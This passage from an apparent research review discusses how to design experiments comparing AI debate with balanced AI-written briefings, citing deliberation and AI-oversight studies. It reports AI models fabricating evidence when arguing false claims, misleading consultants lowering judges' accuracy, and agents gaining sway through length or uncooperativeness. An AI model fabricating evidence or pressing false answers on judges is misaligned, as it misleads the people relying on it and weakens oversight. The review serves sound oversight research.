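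A coach can only help people express what they already know. The first proposal does more to fill gaps in knowledge, but someone must prepare the vetted material, which means writing and checking a balanced briefing. The group would then produce the consensus statement after reading the briefing, so the statement wouldn't replace it. Letting the AI search the web instead leaves the choice of facts to the AI, so this option needs the same checks for bias as a briefing that an AI researches and writes itself.

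Tessler and colleagues also ask how people could check a statement based on a thousand opinions, since it might include points that nobody made. Among other things, they suggest having AI systems criticise or debate the statement. A debate could address a specific question, such as whether the statement omits a major objection, which is easier to judge than whether the city should adopt the charge.

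### One AI author or several voices

In a preregistered experiment from November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues compared one AI author with a group of AI agents (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). They asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between four priorities in an area of AI policy. For deepfakes, the priorities were developing detection tools, teaching people to spot deepfakes, punishing those who post them, and letting people have them removed. Each participant tried three processes in random order, on randomly selected topics.

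| Process | How it produced the budget | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Single AI | One AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using this interview and four simulated ones | 6.1 |
| Deliberating agents | An AI agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| Direct discussion | The participant took part in the discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |

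In both discussions, a separate AI drafted and revised the budget. Participants also rated the agents' process as fairer than the single AI's and about as fair as direct discussion. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, a figure that matches the results of a separate satisfaction questionnaire. On the ten-point scale in the table, the agents closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, or about half.

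Participants stated their preferred budgets before and after each process, and their preferences changed after every one. The average change was 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after the agents' discussion, a small but statistically significant difference. Some of this change might have happened anyway, since no group answered twice with nothing in between. The size of the change also does not show whether preferences became better informed, and the experiment did not measure knowledge or accuracy.

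The single AI drew on as many people's views as the agents did, so a lack of input does not explain its lower ratings. But those ratings don't show that several voices are better than a balanced briefing, because the single AI wrote a policy rather than an account of the arguments. It also told participants that it would work by itself, whereas the agent promised to represent them, and participants may have liked having an agent on their side. Consistent with this, participants whose agents were less cooperative, and so pushed harder for their preferences, were more favourable to the agents' process relative to direct discussion.

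Satisfaction may also be a poor measure of how well people deliberate. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) point out in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* that people may prefer validation to challenge and agreement to productive disagreement. Readers might like a good briefing on the road charge less than a statement that repeats their own view.

Including several speakers does not guarantee that each gets a fair hearing either. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 more deliberations in which the agents represented simulated people. An agent brought the final budget closer to the preference of the person it represented if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, asked for specific numbers or spoke later. Debates with equal word limits and simultaneous speeches avoid the advantages of length and speaking order.

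The researchers had first asked agents to write policies in ordinary language, but the agents agreed at the earliest opportunity in every deliberation, and the simulated people were easily satisfied. The researchers switched to budgets because more money for one priority means less for another, which brought out the disagreements. Agreement on wording can also hide a conflict when people discuss a road charge, so an experiment should ask participants both whether they endorse the statement and whether to adopt the draft.

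### When to include a consensus statement

A consensus statement is the right comparison arm when a group has to adopt a common position that its members can live with. Suppose the council asks a citizens' panel for a joint recommendation on the road charge. Researchers could have some panels watch a debate and then vote, and have others use an AI mediator. The main outcome would be how many members accept the recommendation, including those who began on the losing side. The researchers should then give everyone a balanced briefing and ask again. If acceptance falls much further in the mediated panels than in the debate panels, the mediated panels' agreement probably depended on the statement leaving something out.

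A consensus statement is the wrong comparison arm when the aim is for each judge to reach their own informed judgment. It may omit the best argument for an unpopular answer, and it often includes a recommended answer. If debate judges did better than people who read such a statement, the missing material could explain the result, so the statement would be a weak baseline for much the same reason as consultancy. Any procedure that ends in one agreed answer has the same problem, including Jiang and colleagues' disagreement resolution between AI models.

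The statement is also hard to use as a briefing in practice. If judges help to write it, they spend time forming and defending an opinion, unlike people who read a briefing. If they read another group's statement instead, they can't correct it as that group's members could.

AI mediators can also produce texts that are closer to briefings. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a statement could report what the group agrees on and what it still disputes. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produces a set of statements representing the range of opinion in a group. Either would preserve more of the disagreement, but the content would still come from what the participants happened to know.

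One of the mediator's steps could improve the review of an ordinary briefing. Before residents read the text, the team can ask several dozen of them for their own reasons. The team can then add any reasons that the briefing lacks and the evidence supports, however few people mentioned them.

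## Giving every group the same information, time and attention

If judges spend an hour on the debate about the road charge and five minutes on the briefing, the debate may do better only because of the extra time, even if the briefing is well balanced. Researchers who study deliberation among citizens know this problem well. A deliberative poll gives people reading material, access to experts, new people to talk to and a weekend to think, so it is hard to separate the effect of each.

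*The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* (Sanders, 2012) compared 348 EU citizens who spent three days discussing immigration and climate change near Brussels with 729 people who took no part. The participants became more liberal on immigration, greener and more pro-European, and the others did not. Sanders tested five explanations, including greater knowledge, the quality of the discussions and pressure to conform, and found none of them satisfactory. The study had no information-only control group, which would have received the background material without taking part in discussion, so Sanders could not tell how far the reading alone would have changed people's views.

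### When people can skip the briefing

An information-only group helps only if its members take in the information. Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, tested how much this matters. They ran a field experiment on immigration reform in two US states, whose senators had agreed to receive a report on the results. The 402 participants all had access to the same background document and videos, but used them in different ways:

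- 102 people could read and watch the material or skip it and go straight to the final questions.
- 102 people worked through it alone, in an online questionnaire that copied each stage of the group discussion. They watched the videos and weighed the same trade-offs, and timers kept them from rushing through the screens.
- 198 people discussed it by text chat in 39 moderated groups of two to nine. They considered the pros and cons of a path to citizenship, tighter border security and new rules for employers.

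Afterwards, everyone answered 41 questions about nine outcomes, from satisfaction with the session to knowledge of the facts. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, over the group that could skip the material.

| Outcome | Working alone | Discussion | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 questions together | 3.3 | 5.8 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with the session | 4 | 10 | Yes |
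| Feeling that they had learned or changed their minds | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 3 | 9 | Yes |
| Correct answers in a factual quiz | 7 | 4 | No |

Neither treatment reduced anger about immigration, and the two did not differ significantly in their effects on anxiety, trust in government or people's sense of political influence.

If the researchers had compared discussion only with the group that could skip the material, they would have credited discussion with the full 5.8 points, even though people working alone got more than half of that. The quiz result would have been even more misleading, because discussion would have appeared to teach facts that people learned at least as well alone.

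The same thing can happen with a debate and a briefing. Suppose people answer 70% of factual questions about the road charge correctly after reading the briefing, 68% after reading the debate and 50% after reading neither. If 40% of the briefing group skip their text and everyone in the debate group reads theirs, the briefing group averages

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50% = 62%.

The debate seems to win by six points, although the briefing taught the people who read it slightly more.

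Letting people skip the text is sometimes the right choice. Minozzi and colleagues wanted the group that could skip it to represent ordinary life, in which plenty of information is available online and people can ignore it. A council choosing what to send residents also needs to know which text they would finish, but in that case the debate has to be as easy to skip as the briefing.

The groups in the experiment did not get equal time. People working alone spent 10 to 20 minutes on the questionnaire, while the discussions lasted 45 minutes to an hour. Discussion's remaining 2.5-point advantage therefore includes the effect of at least 25 more minutes with the subject and of a moderator's attention. The extra time should also have helped with the quiz, but the discussion group did no better on it. However, the quiz measured knowledge imprecisely, because it had only six questions and people's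 answers to them were not closely related.

### Whether people change through reading or through discussion

Other studies disagree about how much reading achieves without discussion.

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, report the results of the Tanzanian trial with the half-hour video on natural gas. They surveyed 2,001 adults and showed the video to 702 of them. They invited 401 of these, picked at random, to a two-day event in Dar es Salaam, where 370 people discussed gas policy in groups of about 15 and questioned experts. The researchers later reached 93% of the original sample by phone.

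Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, built an experiment into a weekend deliberative poll around New Haven, Connecticut. The 132 participants received briefing material on two local issues: the future of the airport, and whether towns should share tax revenue from new businesses. Half of the small groups discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing, and everyone filled in a questionnaire before switching. At that point all the participants had received the same reading material and spent the same time in discussion, and they differed only in which issue they had discussed.

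*Means, Motive, and Opportunity in Becoming Informed About Politics* (Esterling, Neblo and Lazer, 2011) reports a study of 2,222 people and twelve members of Congress. Some constituents only read background material on immigration. Others read it and then joined an online session, with 35 minutes of questions to their representative and 25 minutes of chat among themselves. A third group did neither.

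*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) followed an Australian citizens' jury as it considered an environmental issue. A citizens' jury is a small panel that hears evidence and then deliberates.

| Study and outcome | Information without discussion | Information and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Sandefur and colleagues: opinions on gas policy | No significant change on any of five measures | Shifts of 0.27 standard deviations toward exporting gas and 0.29 against paying the revenue out as cash |
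| Sandefur and colleagues: knowledge | Up 0.13 standard deviations | Up 0.33 |
| Farrar and colleagues: opinion on revenue sharing, from −1 to 1 | Changed by −0.01 | Changed by 0.31 |
| Farrar and colleagues: opinion on the airport, from −1 to 1 | Changed by 0.09 | Changed by 0.17, not significantly more |
| Esterling and colleagues: knowledge | 0.25 standard deviations above people who did neither | 0.61 above people who did neither |
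| Goodin and Niemeyer: attitudes | Changed more during the information phase | Changed less during the discussion phase |

Familiarity with the issue explains part of this pattern. In the year before the New Haven event, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned revenue sharing only seven times. Participants also started with more correct answers about the airport (39%, against 25% for revenue sharing). Farrar and colleagues suggest that discussion has less effect when people have already heard the arguments. A road charge that the local paper has covered heavily for a year would therefore be a poor test question, because the debate and the briefing might both fail to change anyone's mind and so look equally good.

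Timing may explain why Minozzi and colleagues found no extra learning from discussion while Esterling and colleagues did. Minozzi and colleagues gave their quiz immediately. Esterling and colleagues handed out the reading a week before the session and tested people a week after it, and much of the learning seems to have happened outside the experiment. Familiarity with the topic cannot explain the difference, since both studies asked Americans about immigration.

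The number of tested facts that came up in a session made no significant difference to what its participants later knew. But participants were 9 percentage points more likely than people who had only read the material to have talked about illegal immigration elsewhere, and 11 points more likely to say that citizens have a duty to keep informed. Minozzi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people learn most while preparing, but the original article attributes most of the gain to the attention participants paid to the issue outside the session. The same effect could occur in an AI experiment that tests judges a week later, if a lively debate leads more of them to read the news than a briefing does.

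The choice of outcome matters too. The Tanzanian video taught people about the gas discovery without changing what they wanted the government to do with the money. A researcher who measured only knowledge would have called the video a success, and one who measured only opinion would have called it a failure. (Sandefur and colleagues describe the knowledge gains from the video and from the full event as statistically indistinguishable. This is hard to square with a gap of 0.20 and standard errors of about 0.05 and 0.06.)

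Gaps in the controls probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Goodin and Niemeyer had no control group, as Minozzi and colleagues point out. Their jurors also received the information before the discussion, and whichever phase came first had the better chance of changing minds. In Tanzania, people at the event spent two days on the subject, while the video group spent half an hour on it and didn't hear the experts' answers.

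The New Haven design controlled better for time and for being with other people, but its discussions also included panels of experts, who brought in new facts. Correct answers about revenue sharing rose by 40 percentage points among people who had discussed it and by only 6 among those who had not. Everyone had received the briefing on both issues, so the 6-point rise suggests that many people had not read it closely. This measure used only two questions.

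### How far these results apply to AI debate

All of these studies tested conversation among citizens, but a judge in an AI debate usually reads in silence. Someone who talks about immigration with strangers has to put an opinion into words and may have to defend it. Reading a debate transcript or a briefing requires neither. In the experiment by Minozzi and colleagues, the people who worked alone had the experience closest to that of an AI debate judge.

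So neither the 2.5 points in that experiment nor the difference of 0.36 standard deviations between discussion and reading in Esterling and colleagues' experiment is a useful forecast of what two AI advocates would add. The true figure could be smaller, because the judge doesn't meet anyone, or larger, because a capable model may argue better than a randomly chosen citizen.

The designs of earlier experiments are easier to reuse here than their effect sizes. Researchers could adapt the New Haven experiment by giving one judge a debate about the road charge and a briefing about a new tram line, and another judge a briefing about the charge and a debate about the tram. Every judge would then spend the same time on the study and get the same attention from the researchers.

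Farrar and colleagues warn that their second round was harder to interpret than the first, because by then each group had already discussed the other issue. A judge who has just watched two advocates attack each other may also read the next briefing more suspiciously. Researchers should randomize the order and plan an analysis that uses only the first text each judge read.

### What to match

The table lists the things that an experiment with a debate group and a briefing group should hold equal.

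| What to match | How to do it | Which group looks better otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and sources | Give the debaters and the briefing's author the same documents, and give all judges the same access to them | The group whose writers or readers had more to draw on |
| Length | Set the same total number of words, counting the replies | Usually debate, because exchanges tend to run long |
| Minimum reading time | Use the same number of pages with the same timer on each | The group that cannot skip, which is usually debate if its speeches appear one at a time |
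| Comprehension checks | Ask the same questions at the same point, using only facts that both texts contain | The group that gets the checks, because they send people back to the text |
| Right to ask questions | Allow the same number of questions and the same length of answer, or allow none | The group that can ask |
| Disclosure of AI authorship | Show everyone the same sentence before they read | Usually the briefing, if its readers take it for human work |
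| Dropouts | Count everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, and report how many left each group | The group that loses more of the people it would have served badly, often the more tiring one |

Which information should be the same depends on the purpose of the study. A team choosing between the two procedures should give both the same source documents but let the finished texts differ. If the team wants to isolate the effect of the debate format on readers, both texts need to contain the same facts, which can be done by drawing the briefing from the debate. In either case, the researchers should list the distinct facts in each text and publish the list with the results.

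A debate and a briefing of the same length can contain different amounts of information. Four speeches may mention the missing discount three times, while a briefing mentions it once and has room for something else. Padding the briefing with repetition would only make it worse, so it is better to leave the texts as they are and report the number of distinct facts alongside the number of words.

People often skip optional reading. Esterling and colleagues assigned background material to some participants, and only 52% of them completed the short survey that came with it. Timers are easy to add online, but they guarantee only that the page was open, so an experiment also needs comprehension checks.

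Researchers should not drop judges who fail a check. If the debate confuses a third of its readers and the team excludes them, only the readers who understood it remain, and the debate looks better than it was. Instead, someone who answers wrongly can see the relevant page once more and then continue. Researchers can safely exclude inattentive people before assigning anyone to a group, because neither text can have affected who passes at that stage. The checks should also differ from any factual questions the study uses to measure learning, or they will teach people the answers.

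The simplest way to give every group the same chance to ask questions is to allow none. The earlier AI experiments give little reason to think that judges would lose much without them. If a team wants to allow questions, the briefing's author should answer from the same documents as the debaters, with a word limit equal to the two debaters' combined limit.

### The effect of knowing that an AI wrote the text

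People judging a debate between two AI systems normally know that AI wrote the arguments. Readers could mistake an unlabelled AI briefing for the work of council staff, and some would trust it more for that reason.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, measured a reaction of this kind. They showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of tasks involved in running a public deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or moderating the tone. Each description named either an AI or a human, chosen at random, and each person saw three of each.

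When an AI did the task, people were less willing to take part, by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations), and expected the deliberation to be of lower quality, by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations). The researchers call this the "AI penalty". People who saw large benefits or few risks in AI showed little or no penalty.

These respondents read about AI but did not use it, and the penalty may shrink with experience. People who tried the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to a human mediator's more often than not. Still, judges in an experiment will often be new to AI debate, and any penalty they apply would not affect an unlabelled briefing.

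Showing both groups the same label solves most of the problem, but the label may affect them differently. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's respondents were especially wary of AI that summarised, highlighted or organised arguments, which is much of what a briefing's author does. They were not asked about AI advocates, so the penalty for a debate could be larger or smaller than for a briefing. Researchers can ask participants about their attitudes to AI before assigning them to groups, then check whether the gap between debate and briefing is wider among sceptics.

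Participants should also see the label saying that the text is AI-written before they are assigned to a group. Anyone who refuses to read AI-written text can then leave at that point, which limits who the results apply to but does not bias the comparison between the groups.

### When more people leave one group

In the experiment by Minozzi and colleagues, 32 people, about one in seven of those who took part in a discussion, never continued to the final survey. The discussion group also had to keep an appointment, while everyone else could start when it suited them. The groups differed in some background characteristics, so the researchers gave some participants more weight than others to even out the differences. This works for characteristics that a survey records, such as age and party, but not for patience or an interest in arguing unless the survey measured them.

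Esterling and colleagues faced a larger version of the problem, because only 37% of the people they assigned to a session took part. They used a statistical model to compare people who were similarly likely to do what the study asked. They had also asked people in advance whether they would be available, and they put the 27% who could not or would not attend in the groups without a session. They report in the appendix that the advantage of discussion stayed the same size when they left these people out of the analysis.

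The Tanzanian team used a simpler method that suits an AI experiment. They kept all 401 people invited to deliberate in the analysis, including the 31 who never travelled, so that the group stayed as randomly assigned. They then calculated how much the people they could not reach by phone might have changed the result. The main analysis found a shift of 0.27 standard deviations toward exporting gas, but it could have been anywhere from 0.21 to 0.33.

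An AI experiment can avoid many of these losses because judges need no appointment and the software can assign them to a group after they have agreed to take part, given their first opinion and read the label.

### A 600-word debate and a 600-word briefing

Suppose a team wants to match a briefing to a 600-word debate about the road charge. The debate has four 150-word speeches, so the briefing has four 150-word pages. The advocates write their openings without seeing each other's, then read both openings before writing their replies.

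| Page | Debate | Briefing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening for the charge: buses would run faster, and the revenue would pay for more of them | The proposal, and what both sides accept |
| 2 | Opening against: hospital cleaners who start before the first bus would have to pay, and the draft has no discount | The case for adopting the draft |
| 3 | Reply for: the council could add a discount later | The case against adopting it |
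| 4 | Reply against: a later promise would bind nobody | The disputed facts, and the dispute about values |

Both groups then see the same fifth page, which states the weight of the evidence in one sentence and does not count toward the 600 words.

Before they are randomly assigned to a group, all judges say whether the council should adopt the draft. They also read the same notice: "An AI model wrote the text on the following pages, using documents that the researchers supplied." The instructions then differ in one respect. Debate judges learn that each advocate has to defend an assigned answer, and briefing readers learn that the author was instructed to favour neither answer.

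On each of the four main pages, the button to continue appears after 30 seconds. To finish a page by then, a judge would have to read 300 words a minute, which is fast but possible. The four pages therefore take at least two minutes, and the software records each judge's actual time. If debate judges average four minutes and briefing readers three, the team should report the difference, since it may be part of how a debate works. The team should not shorten one group's timer to bring the averages together.

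Both groups answer three questions after the fifth page, such as whether the draft contains a discount and what the council would spend the revenue on. Both texts contain the answers. People who read the briefing couldn't answer a question about which advocate raised the discount, because the briefing has no advocates. Neither group can ask questions of its own.

Next, a checker who has not seen the results lists the facts in each text. Suppose the debate contains nine facts, and the briefing contains the same nine plus the time of the first bus and the council's revenue forecast. If the team wants to know which procedure serves residents better, the two extra facts stay, because the debaters had the same documents and could have used them. If the team wants to know whether the contest itself helps, the briefing's author removes the two facts and uses the space to explain the other nine further.

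Dropouts can still distort the comparison. Suppose the team assigns 200 judges to each text, and 170 finish the debate while 190 finish the briefing. In both groups, 60% of those who finish favour the charge, which is 102 people after the debate and 114 after the briefing. The two texts seem to have had the same effect.

But the first opinions reveal that only 6 of the 30 judges who abandoned the debate had favoured the charge, compared with 5 of the 10 who abandoned the briefing. If the team assumes that these people kept their first opinion, support is

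(102 + 6) / 200 = 54% in the debate group and (114 + 5) / 200 = 59.5% in the briefing group.

The apparent tie arose because opponents of the charge gave up on the debate. The assumption could be wrong, so the team should also calculate the lowest and highest possible support. Support after the debate would be 51% if none of the missing judges favoured the charge and 66% if all of them did. For the briefing, the range is 57% to 62%. The debate's range is three times as wide because three times as many people left.

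Farrar and colleagues paid participants $200 when they completed the final questionnaire. Researchers running an AI experiment can also pay on completion, with a smaller sum, as long as both groups get the same amount.

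## What the closest AI experiments have found

No published experiment appears to have compared AI debate with a balanced briefing by a single author, and a search of studies from 2026 found none. Researchers have tested parts of the comparison. Some gave people AI-written arguments for both answers without a debate, while others compared people who received a debate with people who heard only one side. Their results give some idea of how well a briefing would have to perform to improve on these alternatives.

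### Two cases written from the same sources

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, came closest to testing a balanced text on people. They asked 80 participants to decide whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and had tried to make them as misleading as possible. One claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help:

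- no help at all;
- ten Wikipedia paragraphs chosen by a search system, with an average length of 188 words;
- one explanation, for which GPT-3.5 read the ten paragraphs and argued for the answer it considered right;
- two explanations side by side, for which the same model read the same paragraphs and wrote a short case that the claim was true and another that it was false;
- the paragraphs together with the single explanation.

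Participants were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with one explanation. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation, 2.53 minutes with the paragraphs and 2.7 minutes with both.

But the model's single explanation reached the right answer on only 78% of the claims, and the overall averages don't show what happened on the rest.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the single explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
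|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Cases for both answers | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% |

A wrong explanation left people worse off than no help. Seeing both cases repaired this damage, but it cost 14 points on the claims where a single explanation would have been right. Weighting the two columns by how often the explanation was right gives an overall accuracy for the two-sided text of about

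0.78 × 73% + 0.22 × 56% ≈ 69%.

That is a few points below the figure for the paragraphs, but with only 16 people in each group, a gap this size could easily be chance. The safe conclusion is that the two cases reduced overreliance on the AI but did not do better than the sources they came from.

Whether people do better with one explanation or two depends on how often the AI is right. Let *r* be that rate. If people respond as they did in this experiment, the two procedures tie when

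87*r* + 35(1 − *r*) = 73*r* + 56(1 − *r*),

which gives *r* = 60%. At 50%, the usual rate in consultancy experiments, the two-sided text wins by 64.5% to 61%. At the model's actual rate of 78%, the single explanation wins by about six points, so the even split can decide which procedure comes out ahead.

### Why two cases did not do better

Participants also explained how they reached their verdicts. In 42% of these explanations, they had compared the two cases and chosen the more convincing one. In another 27%, the two cases supported the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes conceded the point it was supposed to dispute.

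When the model did argue for a false claim, it sometimes made up the evidence. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in history for wins, when he ranks fifth. The case against the claim gave the correct ranking, but in the case for it, the model simply asserted that he ranked third. Someone who saw only the two cases could not tell which number came from Wikipedia. A tool that marks genuine quotations, such as the one Khan and colleagues gave their judges, might have shown which one did.

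So this condition was a form of double consultancy, although one model wrote both cases. The study included neither a briefing nor a debate. A briefing written from the same ten paragraphs could have reported Torre's ranking once, as a fact, and then explained what made the claim misleading. Adding it would have shown whether the 14-point loss came from having to choose between two cases or from the false statements in one of them. A debate would have shown whether an opponent's reply exposes the false ranking.

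The percentages also date from 2023 and come from GPT-3.5, an old model. A current model would be right more often when it gives a single explanation, which would strengthen the case for using single explanations. It would probably also argue more convincingly for a false claim.

Recchia and colleagues ran a similar comparison as a preliminary experiment. They gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them chat freely with GPT-3.5. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for each answer. This group was right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the group that only chatted. The model alone scored 75%, so participants could have done at least as well by accepting its answer.

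Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed either people or the chatbot alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants were most accurate when they had not talked to the model. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the others. That strategy raises scores without anyone checking the model's arguments, and it no longer provides oversight once the model is more reliable than the person on every question. An experiment on debate and briefings should therefore report how often the model is right by itself, so that readers can see whether people who read either text were more accurate than they would have been by accepting the model's answers.

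### A debate against two columns of search results

In *Argumentative Experience*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) used questions with no answer key, such as whether schools should ban TikTok and whether the United States should adopt a universal basic income. The results below come from their September 2025 revision, for which they redid the analysis.

Forty participants, recruited at a university, explored four topics with a debate system and four with a search engine. In the debate system, GPT-4 played a group of characters, such as a teacher, a student and a school administrator, who took turns giving their views. Participants could add, edit and remove characters and ask for more rounds. The search engine showed extracts from web articles, with those in favour of the proposal in one column and those against it in another.

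An eye tracker recorded what people looked at. The researchers calculated the share of attention each person gave to arguments against their own view, adjusting for the length of the text and the number of characters on each side. A score of 0.5 means equal attention to both sides. The researchers also asked for people's opinions before and after, and combined any shift away from the original opinion with people's confidence.

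| Measure | Debate among characters | Two columns of search results |
|---|---|---|
| Share of viewing time on opposing arguments | 0.524 | 0.545 |
| Average movement away from the original opinion | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The median movement was zero with both systems, so the typical participant ended up about where they had started.

The debate's score is probably too high, because the researchers excluded sessions in which someone looked at only one side. This happened when participants chose only characters from one side of the debate, whereas the search engine showed everyone both columns. In the remaining sessions, participants still chose, on average, about one more character who agreed with them than who disagreed. Those who chose more opposing characters changed their opinions more, but open-minded people may be more likely to do both.

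Participants who can pick the voices can go back to the one-sided reading that a debate and a briefing are both meant to prevent. A debate about the road charge between two assigned advocates would avoid this, because a supporter of the charge could not remove the opponent. A briefing would avoid it too.

One result hinted at an advantage for the debate. Participants whose questionnaire answers showed a stronger tendency toward confirmation bias, a preference for information that supports what one already believes, paid less attention to opposing arguments. This connection was weaker in the debate system, which Shi and colleagues describe as a buffer against individual bias. But the effect was not statistically significant on either eye-tracking measure (*p* = 0.085 and 0.150), so a larger study would need to test it.

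A preliminary check of the data measured whether people had moved toward supporting or opposing each proposal, regardless of their initial opinion. The two systems differed significantly, a result that deserves more attention than the paper gives it. One possible reason is that one of the systems leaned to one side. The main measure could easily miss a lean, because a text that pulls everyone toward supporting a road charge moves opponents away from their original opinion and supporters further into theirs, and the two movements cancel out. A study of debate and briefings should report both measures.

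The two systems also differed in too many ways for the comparison to show what a debate format contributes. The search results linked to published articles. The characters cited no sources because the researchers had removed their web search, which slowed the system down. Participants called the search results trustworthy but hard to read. They found the characters easier to relate to, but some complained that later rounds repeated earlier ones. Shi and colleagues point out that people may have looked longer at opposing extracts because the extracts were difficult, in which case a higher score would not show that they were more open-minded.

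A GPT-4 briefing that listed the characters' arguments for and against would have removed most of these differences. It would have had the same author, facts and reading level as the conversation, and would have differed only in format.

### When separate cases beat a debate

Jiang and colleagues tested debate, double consultancy and their cooperative procedure on the same questions. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to pairs of strong AI models and kept the 620 on which the models disagreed and one was right. Two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges.

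In both debate and double consultancy, each expert defended its first answer for five turns. In the cooperative procedure, the experts looked for the source of their disagreement and could change their answers.

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Cooperation | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the more accurate expert's first answer | 64.6% |

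The paper's main result is that the cooperative procedure beat debate, but its comparison of debate with double consultancy is more relevant to the value of a briefing. Judges did almost eight points better with double consultancy, in which the experts never replied to each other, than with debate. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, judges had done two points better with debate.

Most of the new gap comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions meant to be at the limit of what AI models can answer, on which double consultancy led debate by an average of 17 points. On the other two sets of questions it led by three points, and debate was ahead in half of the individual comparisons. There were hints in Arnesen and colleagues' results that an exchange helps more on harder questions, but here it seemed to help less on them, at least for weak judges. Jiang and colleagues suggest that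 on very complex tasks, following several rounds of interaction may hinder a judge more than it helps.

The strength of the judge seems to matter a great deal. When the researchers tried stronger judges with one pair of experts, cooperation beat debate by about six points with the weakest judges but lost to it by about three with the stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. It is hard to say how a resident reading about a road charge would compare with these judges, so these experiments cannot replace one with human judges.

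The judge also had little effect in the cooperative procedure. The experts agreed on almost every question, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer 605 out of 607 times, so the procedure is about as accurate as the answers the experts agree on. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed questions from Humanity's Last Exam, they often agreed on the wrong answer, and judges were right only about 38% of the time. When the same two models presented separate cases, judges were right about 57% of the time.

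Cooperation relies on honest experts, though Jiang and colleagues expect a dishonest model to undermine debate about as much. But a judge who accepts nearly every answer the experts agree on has little protection if one expert persuades the other of a false answer.

Cooperation both found the source of the disagreement and settled it. A briefing could separate these two effects. A third model would read both experts' independent answers and describe the step where their reasoning diverged and each expert's account of that step, without indicating who was right. If judges did better with this briefing than with double consultancy, knowing where the reasoning diverged would be valuable even without an agreed answer. If they did no better, the benefit of cooperation probably came from the experts correcting each other.

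### People who heard one side or a debate

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on COVID-19, a subject on which many people already held strong opinions. The 68 judges, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, assessed factual claims, such as that cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o supplied the arguments, using reference sources. Judges could ask questions in both debate and consultancy. There were 448 sessions of each kind, and a session took about 11 minutes.

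| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Mainstream beliefs | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical beliefs | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

Debate's final ten-point lead over consultancy came mainly from the judges with mainstream beliefs. Among sceptics, the difference was not statistically significant. Among mainstream judges, the lead was 15 points, but about half of that was because consultancy made these judges less accurate. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debate sessions.

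A more detailed breakdown shows how much harm a misleading consultant did. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only 49% of them kept the right answer. Across all the sessions, judges ended up right 84% of the time after hearing a correct consultant and 37% of the time after hearing an incorrect one. By the same arithmetic as before, consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time. (This assumes that judges would have trusted such a consultant no more than they trusted this one. They might well have trusted it more, which would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.)

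Debate judges were talked out of a correct answer in only about 9% of sessions, but the study can't show whether the debate format protected them, because it didn't test a briefing. The judges who kept a correct answer had at least seen the evidence for it, and a briefing from the same reference sources would have given them that evidence without an advocate to press it. If briefing readers had abandoned correct answers just as rarely, the protection would not have come from the debate format. The study does suggest how large an advantage over a briefing to expect. Debate raised judges' accuracy by about seven points over their initial beliefs, so it would lead by about that much if a briefing taught its readers nothing, and by less if they learned from it.

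Rahman and colleagues also tested whether judges knew how much to trust their own verdicts. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always claimed to be 50% sure would score 0.25. Debate judges did slightly better than that, at 0.231, and consultancy judges did worse, at 0.335. Both groups were overconfident, debate judges especially when they felt most certain. A briefing that states the weight of the evidence might improve judges' sense of how sure to be more than it improves their accuracy.

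The 896 sessions come from only 68 people. Sessions from the same person are likely to resemble each other, so the study provides less information than it would if the 896 sessions came from different people.

### A newer study of unfamiliar topics

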